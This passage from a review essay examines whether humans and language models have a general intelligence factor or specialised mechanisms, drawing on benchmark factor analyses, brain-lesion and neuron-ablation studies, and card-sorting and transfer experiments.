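where $s_l$ adds up how far the person's abilities in domain $l$ exceed what the question demands. Within a domain, one strong process can make up for a weak one, but strength in one domain can't make up for weakness in another. If a man has a 60% chance of managing the attention a puzzle needs and a 90% chance of managing its spatial part, his chance of solving it is 54%. Perfect spatial ability would raise it only to 60%. People with poor control of attention therefore lose marks on many different tests, and the scores correlate.

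Kovacs and Conway regard *g* as a result of these overlaps rather than an ability, but their theory still relies on several domain-general processes. Someone who thinks people use much the same mental processes to reason about law, cooking and chemistry could accept most of the theory. The theory's weakness is that it does not specify which attention processes matter or how they are related, as Conway and colleagues acknowledge.

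### The evidence for a single cause

One argument for a real general ability is that it doesn't seem to matter which tests psychologists use. Krakauer cites research in which *g* factors from independently designed sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95, and *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory and general intelligence* relies on this result to compare people who took different tests. But Thomson's model predicts it too. If each test draws on half of the elements, the total score on 20 tests correlates with the total on another 20 at

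$$\frac{20 \times 0.5}{1 + 19 \times 0.5} = 0.95$$

because each total covers nearly all the elements.

Another argument for *g* as a cause is that it predicts school results, job performance, income, health and lifespan. This makes it useful, but a measure can predict outcomes without causing them. Van der Maas and colleagues contrast a set of thermometers with an economic index. The thermometers' readings agree because the same temperature causes them all, whereas the index summarises the success of many businesses without causing it. Both the temperature and the index could still help predict other things.

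The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised an objection to sampling theories that is harder to answer. They pointed out that some very narrow tests correlate strongly with *g*, although a narrow test should draw on few elements. Some tests that look unrelated, such as scanning a picture and scanning one's memory, also correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and backwards often correlate only modestly. A single cause that affected some tasks more than others could explain this. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust, and outsiders may be wrong about which tasks share processes.

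After more than a century, psychologists still do not agree on what the single cause of the *g* factor would be. Candidates include the speed of mental processing, working memory and the efficiency of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. If some brains had a better energy supply than others, all their specialised mechanisms might work better, so people would show a *g* factor with a single biological cause even if their minds consisted entirely of such mechanisms. Finding such a cause would therefore not prove that people have a general ability to reason.

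In *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, Serpico and Frixione (2018) accept the correlations as a stable finding but advise AI researchers not to treat *g* as a mechanism they can copy. This advice seems right, because the correlations alone do not show what produced them.

### General factors in language models

When researchers analyse AI models' benchmark scores as they would people's scores on mental tests, they usually find a strong general factor. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 language models on 12 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for about 66% of the differences in scores. They thought "achievement" described this factor better than "intelligence", because the benchmarks reflected acquired knowledge more than reasoning about unfamiliar problems. But an earlier study, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues in 2023, found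 three factors in a sample of 29 models, whose scores had an average correlation of 0.56.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) report a larger analysis, covering 156 models and 10 benchmarks, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores and correlated with every benchmark at more than 0.76. They sensibly conclude that many benchmarks measure much the same thing.

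*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in late 2025, found a weaker general factor, with the first component accounting for about half of the variance. Models that were good at using computers to carry out tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics scored highly on a second component, which was of borderline statistical significance. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness". Many models had scores for only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This may have strengthened the general factor by making models look more consistent than they are.

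The percentages in these studies are not directly comparable. Ilić and Gignac's 66% came from a different kind of factor analysis, which also allowed for four narrower groups of abilities. Their benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.73, for which the formula gives a first principal component of at least 75%. The choice of benchmarks matters too. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so the subject of a benchmark made surprisingly little difference.

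A strong factor also does not show that a model has broad abilities. If three models scored 10%, 20% and 30% respectively on every benchmark, their scores would be perfectly correlated and a single factor would explain all the differences between them, but all three would fail most of the questions. If each gained 60 points on every benchmark, they would answer most questions correctly, but the correlations would stay the same.

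### Krakauer's rise and fall

Krakauer asked whether the general factor changes over time. He collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks from February 2019 to December 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, so most of his results use four or five benchmarks. The table shows his results for four of these: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (simple arithmetic word problems), MATH (competition mathematics problems) and HumanEval (writing short computer programs).

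| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He argues that models improved at everything together in the second period because every developer followed the same approach of training larger networks on more data. Developers then began to specialise, and some built models that reason at length before they answer. He concludes that AI is moving towards a more varied set of abilities rather than a single general intelligence.

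The final figure of 64% comes from only four models, which is too few to support a conclusion. Krakauer checked his other results by randomly shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models, which removes any real correlation. With seven models, the first component still explained 64% or more of the variance in the shuffled scores one time in twenty, and with four models this would happen more often. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.43 in a sample of four, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true correlation is about −0.90 to 0.98.

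Krakauer also reports that a second component emerged in this period, with a variance of 1.88. That can't be correct, because the components of four tests have a total variance of 4 and the first already accounts for 2.56. The correct value is about 1.41, which is still above 1, a common threshold for counting a component. However, Krakauer acknowledges that data from four models are not enough to confirm a second factor.

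When Krakauer adds models to the sample one by one instead of separating them by period, the first component's share of the variance never falls below 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. He thinks the early models hide the later decline, so he relies more on a comparison that adds a fifth benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. With seven models in each period, the first component's share falls from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third. He argues that release dates can't explain this fall, because models within a six-month period were released at nearly the same time.

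However, the second period lasted thirteen months. By his own estimate, MATH scores rose by 34 percentage points a year, so differences in release date could have raised the 92%. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach full marks, the differences between them shrink and chance has a larger effect, which can lower correlations even without specialisation. Specialisation may well have contributed, but fourteen models are too few to separate it from these causes.

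Krakauer's evidence that models trade one ability against another is weaker than it looks. After he removed the general factor from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But that factor weights all five tests almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. If those scores vary by the same amount on each test, their average correlation has to be about −1/4, whether or not there are any trade-offs.

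Among the remainders, MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated positively, as did GSM8K and HumanEval, which could reflect a difference between hard reasoning and routine execution. But the component that separates these two pairs accounts for only about 7% of the total variance, compared with 90% for the general factor. The correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond also fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third, so it may not be a lasting feature of language models.

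### Why models are poor subjects

Psychologists try to test people who are fairly independent of one another. Krakauer points out that language models are not independent, because developers build each one to improve on the last. In his data, 11 of the 39 models are versions of Claude and 10 come from OpenAI.

Release date alone can produce a general factor. Suppose release date explains 60% of the differences in models' scores on a mathematics benchmark and 60% on a law benchmark, and both scores rise over time. The two scores would then correlate at 0.6 even if nothing else connected them. Krakauer found that release date explains between 47% and 72% of the differences, depending on the benchmark, so he subtracted the average improvement over time from each score. Among 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, this reduced the share of the differences explained by the first component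 from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations remained positive.

So something other than progress over time connects the scores. One likely cause is size, since developers often release large and small versions of a model in the same year. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large collection of results from models with published sizes and found that the dominant factor seemed to reflect little more than size. When he added size to the statistical model separately, this factor disappeared and the fit improved.

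Model size is a common cause of scores on different tests, and nobody has found a cause of that kind for people. But it is not necessarily a single ability. A library with twice as many books will usually be better on both botany and tax law, even though its botany books don't cover tax. Similarly, a larger network may learn more separate skills from the same text, or it may learn better general methods of reasoning. The general factor would look similar in either case.

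Models also learn from much the same text on the internet. If a good explanation of probability appears in all their training data, they may all handle probability well, which could raise their scores on benchmarks in medicine, finance and physics. Developers choose training data with known benchmarks in mind. A developer that works on mathematics, programming and science at the same time will produce models that improve at all three, even if progress in one does nothing for the others.

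Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and anything that raises it improves performance everywhere. In a "contingent" world, developers work separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer use and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

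### Separating a common mechanism from common training

Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for, to see whether scores still follow the general factor. It notes that outsiders can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual, because they don't know what the models saw in training. It also notes that the known examples may be a biased sample, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention.

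Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for ten models from 2025 and compared the scores with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks. The combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with that average, which is consistent with a broad common ability. But for one of the tests, Raven's matrices, which involves choosing the missing piece of a pattern, the correlation was only 0.09 when the puzzles were images. With ten models, the true value of this second correlation could be anywhere between about −0.57 and 0.68, so the result is a reason to test more models but not yet evidence of a separate ability. The high correlation is also ambiguous, because better-funded developers may produce models that are better at everything for many separate reasons.

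An experiment would be more informative than another correlation. Researchers could train several copies of one model further, each on a different subject, such as competition mathematics, contract law or the grammar of an invented language, and then test every copy on all of these subjects and on some that no copy had practised. The copies would share the same size, release date and original training data, so none of these could explain a difference between them.

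If the general factor comes mainly from one mechanism and further training strengthens it, the copy that practised mathematics should also improve at law and grammar, and most of all on the tests that depend most on the general factor. If Thomson's account is closer to the truth, that copy should improve only on tests that use some of the same elements as mathematics. If mutualism is right, it should be not much better at law at first but learn it faster than the other copies. If the general factor comes only from developers training models for everything at once, each copy should improve only at what it practised.

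The researchers would also need a copy trained on easy questions in the same format as the hard ones. Otherwise a model might appear to reason better about law when it had only learned to follow instructions or to set out its answers as the examiner expects. Developers could run this experiment on their largest models. Other researchers would have to use smaller models with public training data, and small models may transfer less of what they learn from one subject to another than large ones.

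## Specialised and shared machinery in brains and neural networks

Correlated test scores could come from one general ability or from many overlapping ones. Damage can provide more direct evidence. If losing part of the brain leaves a person unable to do one task but just as good at another, the two tasks can't depend equally on that part. Researchers can examine language models in the same way, by switching off chosen parts and seeing which abilities decline.

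### What face blindness can show

Brain damage can cause face blindness, which impairs the recognition of faces but not of other things. This may happen because the brain has a mechanism just for faces, or because faces look so alike that they are harder to recognise. Suppose that recognising objects takes 50 units of a general visual ability, recognising faces takes 80, and a healthy person has 100. Damage that reduced the ability to 60 would then cause face blindness, even if no part of the brain specialised in faces.

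No amount of damage to this one ability could have the opposite effect, so a person who recognised faces but not objects would refute the explanation. In 1997 the psychologist Morris Moscovitch and his colleagues described such a person, C.K. After a head injury, he could not recognise many everyday objects, but he recognised faces as well as other people do. When he looked at a painting by Arcimboldo, who composed portraits out of fruit and vegetables, he saw the face but not the vegetables.

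Two opposite patterns like these form a *double dissociation*. According to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, the usual conclusion is that the two damaged areas are relatively independent in function. The word "relatively" matters because a double dissociation doesn't require separate modules. Suppose that brain area A provides 70% of the ability to recognise faces and 30% of the ability to recognise objects, and area B provides the rest. Damage that halves A's contribution leaves 65% of the ability to recognise faces and 85% of the ability to recognise objects. A person who needs 75% for each task will then fail to recognise faces but still recognise objects. Halving B's contribution has the reverse effect.

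*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites a 1993 study in which David Plaut and Tim Shallice produced opposite deficits in a small neural network by damaging it to different degrees, even though the network had no separate modules.

Researchers also cannot tell from a double dissociation whether a mechanism is inborn. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys they had raised without letting them see any faces did not develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces.

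### Language areas and the multiple-demand network

The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues have spent years testing whether language and reasoning use the same parts of the brain. They use functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They first find each volunteer's language areas, which respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. In the frontal lobe, these areas lie beside areas with quite different functions, and their position varies from person to person, so averaging many brains would blur the different areas together.

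Many of the neighbouring areas belong to the *multiple-demand network*, a set of frontal and parietal areas that the neuroscientist John Duncan has studied for decades. These areas become more active when people do harder tasks of many kinds, such as remembering locations, doing arithmetic, reading computer code or switching attention, so the network is the brain's best candidate for domain-general machinery. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* suggests that complex tasks are hard partly because people have to select and assemble the right steps. People with low *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems where earlier learning helps little, make more mistakes as the number of rules grows, even when they know some rules don't currently apply.

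Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested whether logic depends on language. In one task, volunteers saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and worked out the rule. In another, they judged arguments such as "If the block is large, then it is not yellow. The block is yellow. So, the block is not large." The brain's language areas responded only slightly more when people had to find a rule than when they applied one they already knew. They responded no more to hard arguments than to easy ones.

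The multiple-demand network responded strongly when people looked for rules or solved puzzles made of shapes. It did not respond to the difficulty of the arguments, which engaged other frontal and parietal areas. So even this general network does not seem to handle all reasoning.

Brain activity shows that an area takes part in a task, but not that the task depends on it. For example, the language areas are active when people make sense of pictured events. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* studied two people with extensive damage to these areas and concludes that the task does not require them.

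Kean and colleagues therefore also tested two people, S.A. and G.S., who had severe *aphasia*, a loss of language through brain damage. Neither could reliably work out who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet S.A. found 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, scores not significantly different from those of healthy people. Both also scored well above average for their age on the shape puzzles.

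Baldo and colleagues take the opposite view in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (2015). They find that people with the most severe aphasia reason poorly, and they object that the well-known cases of intact reasoning involve people who have lost grammar but still understand single words. This objection applies to S.A., who did well at matching words to pictures in the study of pictured events. S.A.'s results are good evidence that logic doesn't need grammar, but they don't show whether single words help.

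Kean and colleagues reply that strokes often destroy neighbouring areas as well as the language areas, so finding both losses together is weak evidence that one causes the other. The variety among patients supports their argument. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* reports on 17 people who had lost nearly all language. Their other abilities ranged from almost normal in some patients to severely impaired in others.

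These findings weaken Carruthers's proposal that people use language to combine ideas from different domains. He cited evidence that adults failed to combine two clues about a room while repeating speech aloud. Kean and colleagues point out that this repetition mainly occupies brain areas for hearing and pronouncing speech, not the higher-level language areas. However, S.A. and G.S. had used language for decades before their injuries, so it may still have helped them learn to reason.

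Separate systems can also exchange information freely. For example, the language areas must interpret "If the block is large" before other areas can reason about it. The dissociation is therefore not evidence of encapsulation, the most important of Fodor's marks of a module.

### Brain damage and fluid intelligence

If people use the multiple-demand network to solve new problems, damage to it should lower their fluid intelligence. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (2018), Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues tested this prediction in 80 people with lasting brain damage. They used scans of healthy volunteers to estimate how likely each point in the brain was to belong to the multiple-demand network or to the language areas, then added up these probabilities across each patient's damaged tissue. They also compared each patient's scores on two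 sets of puzzles with their estimated score before the damage.

Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence, with a correlation of −0.30. Damage to the language areas made no difference (0.04). The researchers also measured verbal fluency by counting how many words beginning with a given letter each patient could produce in a minute. Fluency was lower in patients with more damage to the language areas (−0.28), while damage to the multiple-demand network had no significant effect.

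The design of the study helped to produce this apparently clear double dissociation. Woolgar and colleagues excluded anyone with obvious aphasia, who were the people whose reasoning was most likely to have suffered from a loss of language. They also removed the part of the fluency scores that fluid intelligence could predict, which would hide much of any effect of damage to the multiple-demand network. The main result is also modest, because a correlation of −0.30 means that damage to the network accounts for only about 9% of the variation in how much fluid intelligence patients had lost.

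A larger study did not find this effect. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, gave 12 of Raven's matrices, the missing-piece puzzles, to 227 patients and 165 healthy people. Only patients with frontal damage did worse, especially if the damage was on the right. Neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network made a difference to scores.

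That is serious evidence against Duncan's account, but the comparison was weaker than the number of patients suggests. Of the patients with brain scans, 153 had some damage to the network and only 23 had none. Cipolotti and colleagues also measured the extent of the damage as the share of damaged tissue that lay inside the network. By this measure, 2 cm³ of damage entirely inside the network counts as 100%, while 40 cm³ of damage half inside it counts as 50%, although it destroys ten times as much of the network.

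General intelligence may also depend on the connections between brain areas. In *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010), Gläscher and colleagues studied 241 patients and found that *g* was lower after damage to certain frontal and parietal areas and to the white matter that connects brain areas. They suggest that *g* reflects how well the brain integrates verbal, spatial and other processes. If so, specialised areas could produce a general ability by working together.

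Puzzles may also fail to measure part of what makes people capable. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) report in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* that a loss of fluid intelligence predicts poor scores on several standard tests of frontal function but not on a more lifelike task. In 1991, Shallice and Paul Burgess described patients who could still solve puzzles and did well on standard tests but could not organise a few errands.

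### Reading and the visual cortex of blind people

Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people could not read until the last few centuries, so no part of the brain can have evolved for reading. Yet when people learn to read, a small area on the underside of the left hemisphere starts to respond strongly to written words. It is in roughly the same place in readers of Chinese and English. Damage there can leave people unable to read even what they have just written, although they can still speak and see. A specialised area in an adult brain is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the area evolved for its present function.

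Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen think reading takes over cortex that was already good at recognising shapes and had suitable connections to the language areas. The philosopher Michael Anderson proposes more generally that people acquire new skills mainly by combining existing circuits in new ways, which he calls *neural reuse*. *Beyond modular and non-modular states* treats this idea as a refinement of massive modularity, because each circuit could keep a narrow function and still contribute to many skills.

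*Book review of the adaptable mind* explains a drawback of that defence of modularity: the more networks a small circuit takes part in, the more abstract its contribution becomes, until it is no longer a genuine module. For example, a circuit that detects where two lines meet could help recognise letters, tools and buildings, so it would be specialised for a computation but not for any one subject.

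The visual cortex of people born blind shows how much experience can change what a brain area does. It becomes active when they read Braille and contributes to the reading. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the visual cortex of people blind from an early age, which caused them to make mistakes in reading Braille. Sighted people given the same pulses could still identify letters by touch. In 2000 Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a blind woman who could no longer read Braille after strokes damaged both sides of her visual cortex.

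However, a brain area can't take over just any job. The review of *The Adaptable Mind* notes that much of the cortex develops on a schedule that does not depend on activity, and that many regions change little even after injury or the loss of a sense. For example, no other part of S.A.'s or G.S.'s brain took over grammar.

### Switching off parts of language models

It is hard to tell from an adult brain whether evolution or learning divided it into specialised parts. A language model starts with random numbers, so any parts that specialise in arithmetic or grammar must have developed during training. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for such parts in six models with 24 to 123 billion adjustable numbers. They examined the models' *neurons*, units that each combine many inputs into a single number, called the activation.

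They gave each model pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and scored each neuron $i$ by

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right) \nabla_i \mathcal{L}$$

The two $z$ terms are the neuron's activations on the two problems, and $\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$ is how strongly a small change in its activation would affect the model's preference for one answer over the other. If a neuron's activations are 5 and 2 and $\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$ is 0.1, its score is 0.3.

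Han and colleagues repeated this for 46 tasks in four domains. For each task, they replaced the activations of the most influential 0.1% of neurons with those from the alternative problem. They then tested the model on the other tasks. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Neurons switched off | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
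| Language | 20.4 | less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning (mathematics, logic, code) | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Across all pairs of tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when both tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were in different domains. Formal reasoning strongly influences the 25.9-point average because it includes 20 of the 46 tasks, and so about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. If the four domains had equal weight, the average would be about 19 points, still much larger than the drop between domains. Models without their language neurons made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned well, while models without their physical-reasoning neurons wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

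Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might just be responding to words about feelings or materials. Han and colleagues tested this possibility on GPT-2, an old model that represents the meanings of such words but can't solve the problems. Its neurons distinguished language tasks from reasoning tasks, but not the three kinds of reasoning.

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) tested this more directly by giving five smaller models the same expression with different instructions. The models used different circuits to calculate 2 * 1 + 3 than to spell it out in words, but similar circuits for calculations in digits and in words. They also used largely different circuits to find which part of an expression to calculate first than to find the structure of a sentence.

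The models' organisation mirrors that of the human brain less closely than Han and colleagues conclude. They grouped logic with arithmetic because they expected both to use the multiple-demand network in people, but Kean and colleagues found that hard logical arguments did not engage it. If models use the same neurons for logic and arithmetic, they differ from people in this respect. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* also reports that damaged models and people with aphasia have quite different mixtures of symptoms.

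The method is also bad at finding general machinery. A neuron that helps the model keep track of the question in every kind of problem would have the same activation for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so its score would be zero, however much the model depended on it. The results are therefore good evidence that models have specialised parts, but not that they lack shared ones.

Other experiments suggest that models have both shared and specialised machinery. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes a core that models need for every language, and smaller parts that matter more for English, Chinese or French. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues found that switching off the 0.5% of units most involved in grammar lowered scores on a grammar test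 by 5.3%, compared with 1.0% for random units. When they switched off 5% of the units, the drops were 15.2% and 12.7%, so the choice of units mattered much less.

The method can also change the answer. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used Fedorenko's comparison between sentences and made-up words to find "language units" in models, and showed that models did badly on language tasks when these units were disabled. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), object that setting a unit to zero can put the model in a state that never occurred in training, which can harm performance for reasons unrelated to the unit's normal function. Han and colleagues partly avoid this by using activations from a similar problem instead of zeros.

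*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for separate Chinese and English neurons in 17 models. Switching off the Chinese neurons impaired Chinese more than English in all 17, but only 5 showed a full double dissociation. How cleanly the languages separated depended on how the researchers measured a neuron's importance.

### Experts that do not match human subjects

Developers build divisions into some models. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, certain layers contain many small networks, called "experts", and a router that sends each piece of text to the few experts it scores highest. If a layer has 64 experts and the router picks 8, each piece of text passes through only an eighth of them. This lets developers build a larger model without a matching increase in computation. Training does not reward the router for dividing the work by subject, so an "expert" need not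 specialise in a field such as medicine or law.

The router learns whatever division helps the model to predict text. It chooses experts separately for each word or piece of a word, in each layer that has them. Developers often add a penalty for using some experts much more than others, even though some subjects are more common than others in the training text. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that the experts do specialise, but that we should not expect their specialities to match human categories unless developers train for this.

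For each expert, *RouterInterp* (2026) identified the 20 text features that best predicted when the router would select that expert, and grouped them by meaning. Each expert's features fell into about 11 groups on average, though they were more closely related than randomly selected features.

The same few experts in a mixture-of-experts model may do most of the processing on every subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, call this group a "standing committee" and find that it handles sentence structure and the framework of reasoning, while the other experts supply knowledge of particular subjects. This arrangement resembles a general mechanism supported by specialised ones, but the committee doesn't closely match the human multiple-demand network, because people process sentence structure in their language areas instead.

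### How learning produces specialised parts

Han and colleagues think that neural networks develop specialised parts to avoid interference. If the same neurons handled arithmetic and social reasoning, an adjustment that improved one would often make the other worse, so training tends to separate them. They cite a network that learned to recognise both faces and objects and developed a separate part for each, although its designers had not built in the division. A person could therefore develop a face area in the brain, and later become face-blind, without having inherited a mechanism just for faces.

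Han and colleagues also compare the similarity between models and brains to the independent evolution of wings in bats and birds, and suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems. But language models are not independent of brains in this way, because they learn from text by people whose brains already separate social from physical reasoning. Models could pick up this separation from the text, since a novel about jealousy and a manual about bridges differ in ways that reflect how their writers think. The network that learned faces and objects is better evidence for a general tendency because it learned from images, although people still chose the two tasks.

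Evidence from brain damage and scans indicates that people use more than one mechanism for reasoning. It is still consistent with a weaker general view, in which much the same learning procedure works on many subjects and a shared network helps with many, but not all, hard tasks. Adults rely on many partly separate mechanisms, and inherited connections probably influence where these develop and what they can learn to do. But the reading area is strong evidence that not every specialised part of the mind evolved for its present job.

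## Cognitive flexibility: how people and AI handle unfamiliar tasks

A specialised skill can get in the way when the task changes. Someone who moves from Britain to France has to stop looking right first when she crosses the road and start looking left. *Cognitive flexibility* is psychologists' term for the ability to drop a rule or strategy that has stopped working and adopt another. Instinct and teaching can prepare people only for tasks that somebody has met before, so when a task is new to everyone, they must find out for themselves what works.

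### The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test

The best-known test of flexibility is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which dates from the 1940s. It works like this:

1. Four cards lie on the table. They show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles.
2. The examiner hands over another card, say three red stars, and asks which of the four it goes with. By colour it goes with the triangle, by shape with the green stars, and by number with the crosses.
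3. The examiner says only "right" or "wrong". If the hidden rule is colour, a person who tries number and then shape hears "wrong" twice, switches to colour and starts to hear "right".
4. After ten correct answers in a row, the examiner changes the rule to shape without announcing it.
5. The person's next match by colour is wrong. She has to realise that the rule has changed and look for the new one.

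The first error after a rule change is unavoidable, because she learns of the change only by making it. If she keeps sorting by colour after that, the examiner counts her errors as *perseverative*, separately from other errors. In 1963 the neuropsychologist Brenda Milner reported that patients with frontal-lobe damage made many more perseverative errors than other patients.

### Ten AI models sort the cards

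Haznitrama and colleagues gave a version of this test to the ten models from 2025 whose benchmark scores they had analysed. The rule changed after five correct answers in a row. The easy version had three possible rules, and the hard version added the card's background colour as a fourth. A model's score for each rule was 5 divided by the number of guesses it took to complete the rule, or zero if it never did. Some tests described the cards in words, and others showed pictures.

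The table gives the average scores of seven of the models and of 11 young adults. The models always had a record of their earlier guesses, so the human scores come from the condition in which people had one too.

| | Words, easy | Words, hard | Pictures, easy | Pictures, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
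| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| GLM 4.5V | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

The best models did about as well as people, but even a perfect reasoner would score little higher. After the rule changes, it would usually get the first card wrong. Two of the three possible rules would then remain, and a guess between them would be right half the time. The new rule therefore takes six or seven guesses, for an average score of about 0.77. Lucky guesses and cards that match in two ways at once can raise this slightly. The test can identify an inflexible model, but it can't establish whether a model that does well is more flexible than people.

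The weak models failed in the way the test was designed to detect. On the easy text version, once feedback had eliminated at least one rule, Qwen3-VL-235B chose a rule that had been ruled out 73% of the time, while GPT-5 never did.

Grok 4.1 Fast switched rules as well as people did when the cards were described in text, but almost never did when it was shown images of them. A model that mistakes a star for a cross will also misinterpret the examiner's feedback, so errors in perception can look like a failure to switch rules. Raven's matrices show a similar pattern. People solve about 81% of the picture puzzles, while GPT-5 solved 28%. On puzzles made of letters and symbols, people solved 43% and GPT-5 solved 54%.

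The instructions also made the task easier than the clinical test. The models were told that an error could mean the rule had changed, and people in the study received a similar warning, whereas patients in a clinic normally have to discover this themselves. Success at card sorting was also a poor predictor of flexibility on other tasks. Across the ten models, scores on the hard text version had a correlation of only 0.24 with a benchmark that measures how well models cope with a sudden change of task. With so few models, a correlation that weak cannot be distinguished from no relationship.

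### Chess, music and memory training

If people had one general capacity that grew stronger with use, a demanding hobby should make them better at everything. Psychologists distinguish *near transfer*, improvement on tasks similar to the one practised, from *far transfer*, improvement on tasks quite unlike it.

Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have looked for far transfer in several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. In 2017 they found that working-memory training improved children's scores on other memory tasks by 0.46 standard deviations, enough to move an average child from the 50th percentile to the 68th. Scores on other mental and school tests rose by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move the same child to the 55th.

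Chess lessons at first looked more promising, with an average gain of 0.34 in Sala and Gobet's 2016 analysis. But most of those studies compared chess players with children who had no new activity, and children often do better when given any exciting new activity. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Sala and Gobet reported that better-designed studies found smaller benefits from chess, music and memory training. John Jerrim and colleagues ran a much larger trial in 100 English primary schools, half of which taught chess for 30 weeks. A year later, the chess pupils were no better at mathematics than the others.

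Research on music lessons followed the same course. In 2020 Sala and Gobet pooled 54 studies with nearly 7,000 children. The average gain in cognitive and academic skills was about 0.2 standard deviations in studies that neither assigned children at random nor gave the comparison group another activity, and about zero in those that did both. Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann disputed this in 2022, arguing from the same data that a small benefit remains. Even if they are right, that benefit is far smaller than the children's gains in music itself.

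Expertise can be narrow even within one ability. In a 1980 experiment, a student known as S.F. practised remembering strings of digits for more than 230 hours. He went from 7 digits to 79, largely by treating groups of them as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could remember about six. Similarly, in 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon found that after a five-second glance, a chess master could reconstruct much more of a position from a real game than a beginner could, but lost nearly all of this advantage when the pieces were placed at random.

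### Whether failed transfer counts against a general capacity

These results fit poorly with one version of the general view, that human intelligence relies on one compact method. If it did, practice on one kind of problem should help with others, but most of what a chess player learns is evidently specific to chess.

A general capacity could still exist without growing through practice. Longer legs would help with some steps in both football and dancing, but neither activity makes an adult's legs longer. Likewise, S.F. may have used a general ability to invent his system of running times, and practice may have improved the system but not the ability. Training studies measure whether a general capacity changes, not whether people have one. S.F. was an ordinary student who learned an unheard-of skill, which is some evidence that they do.

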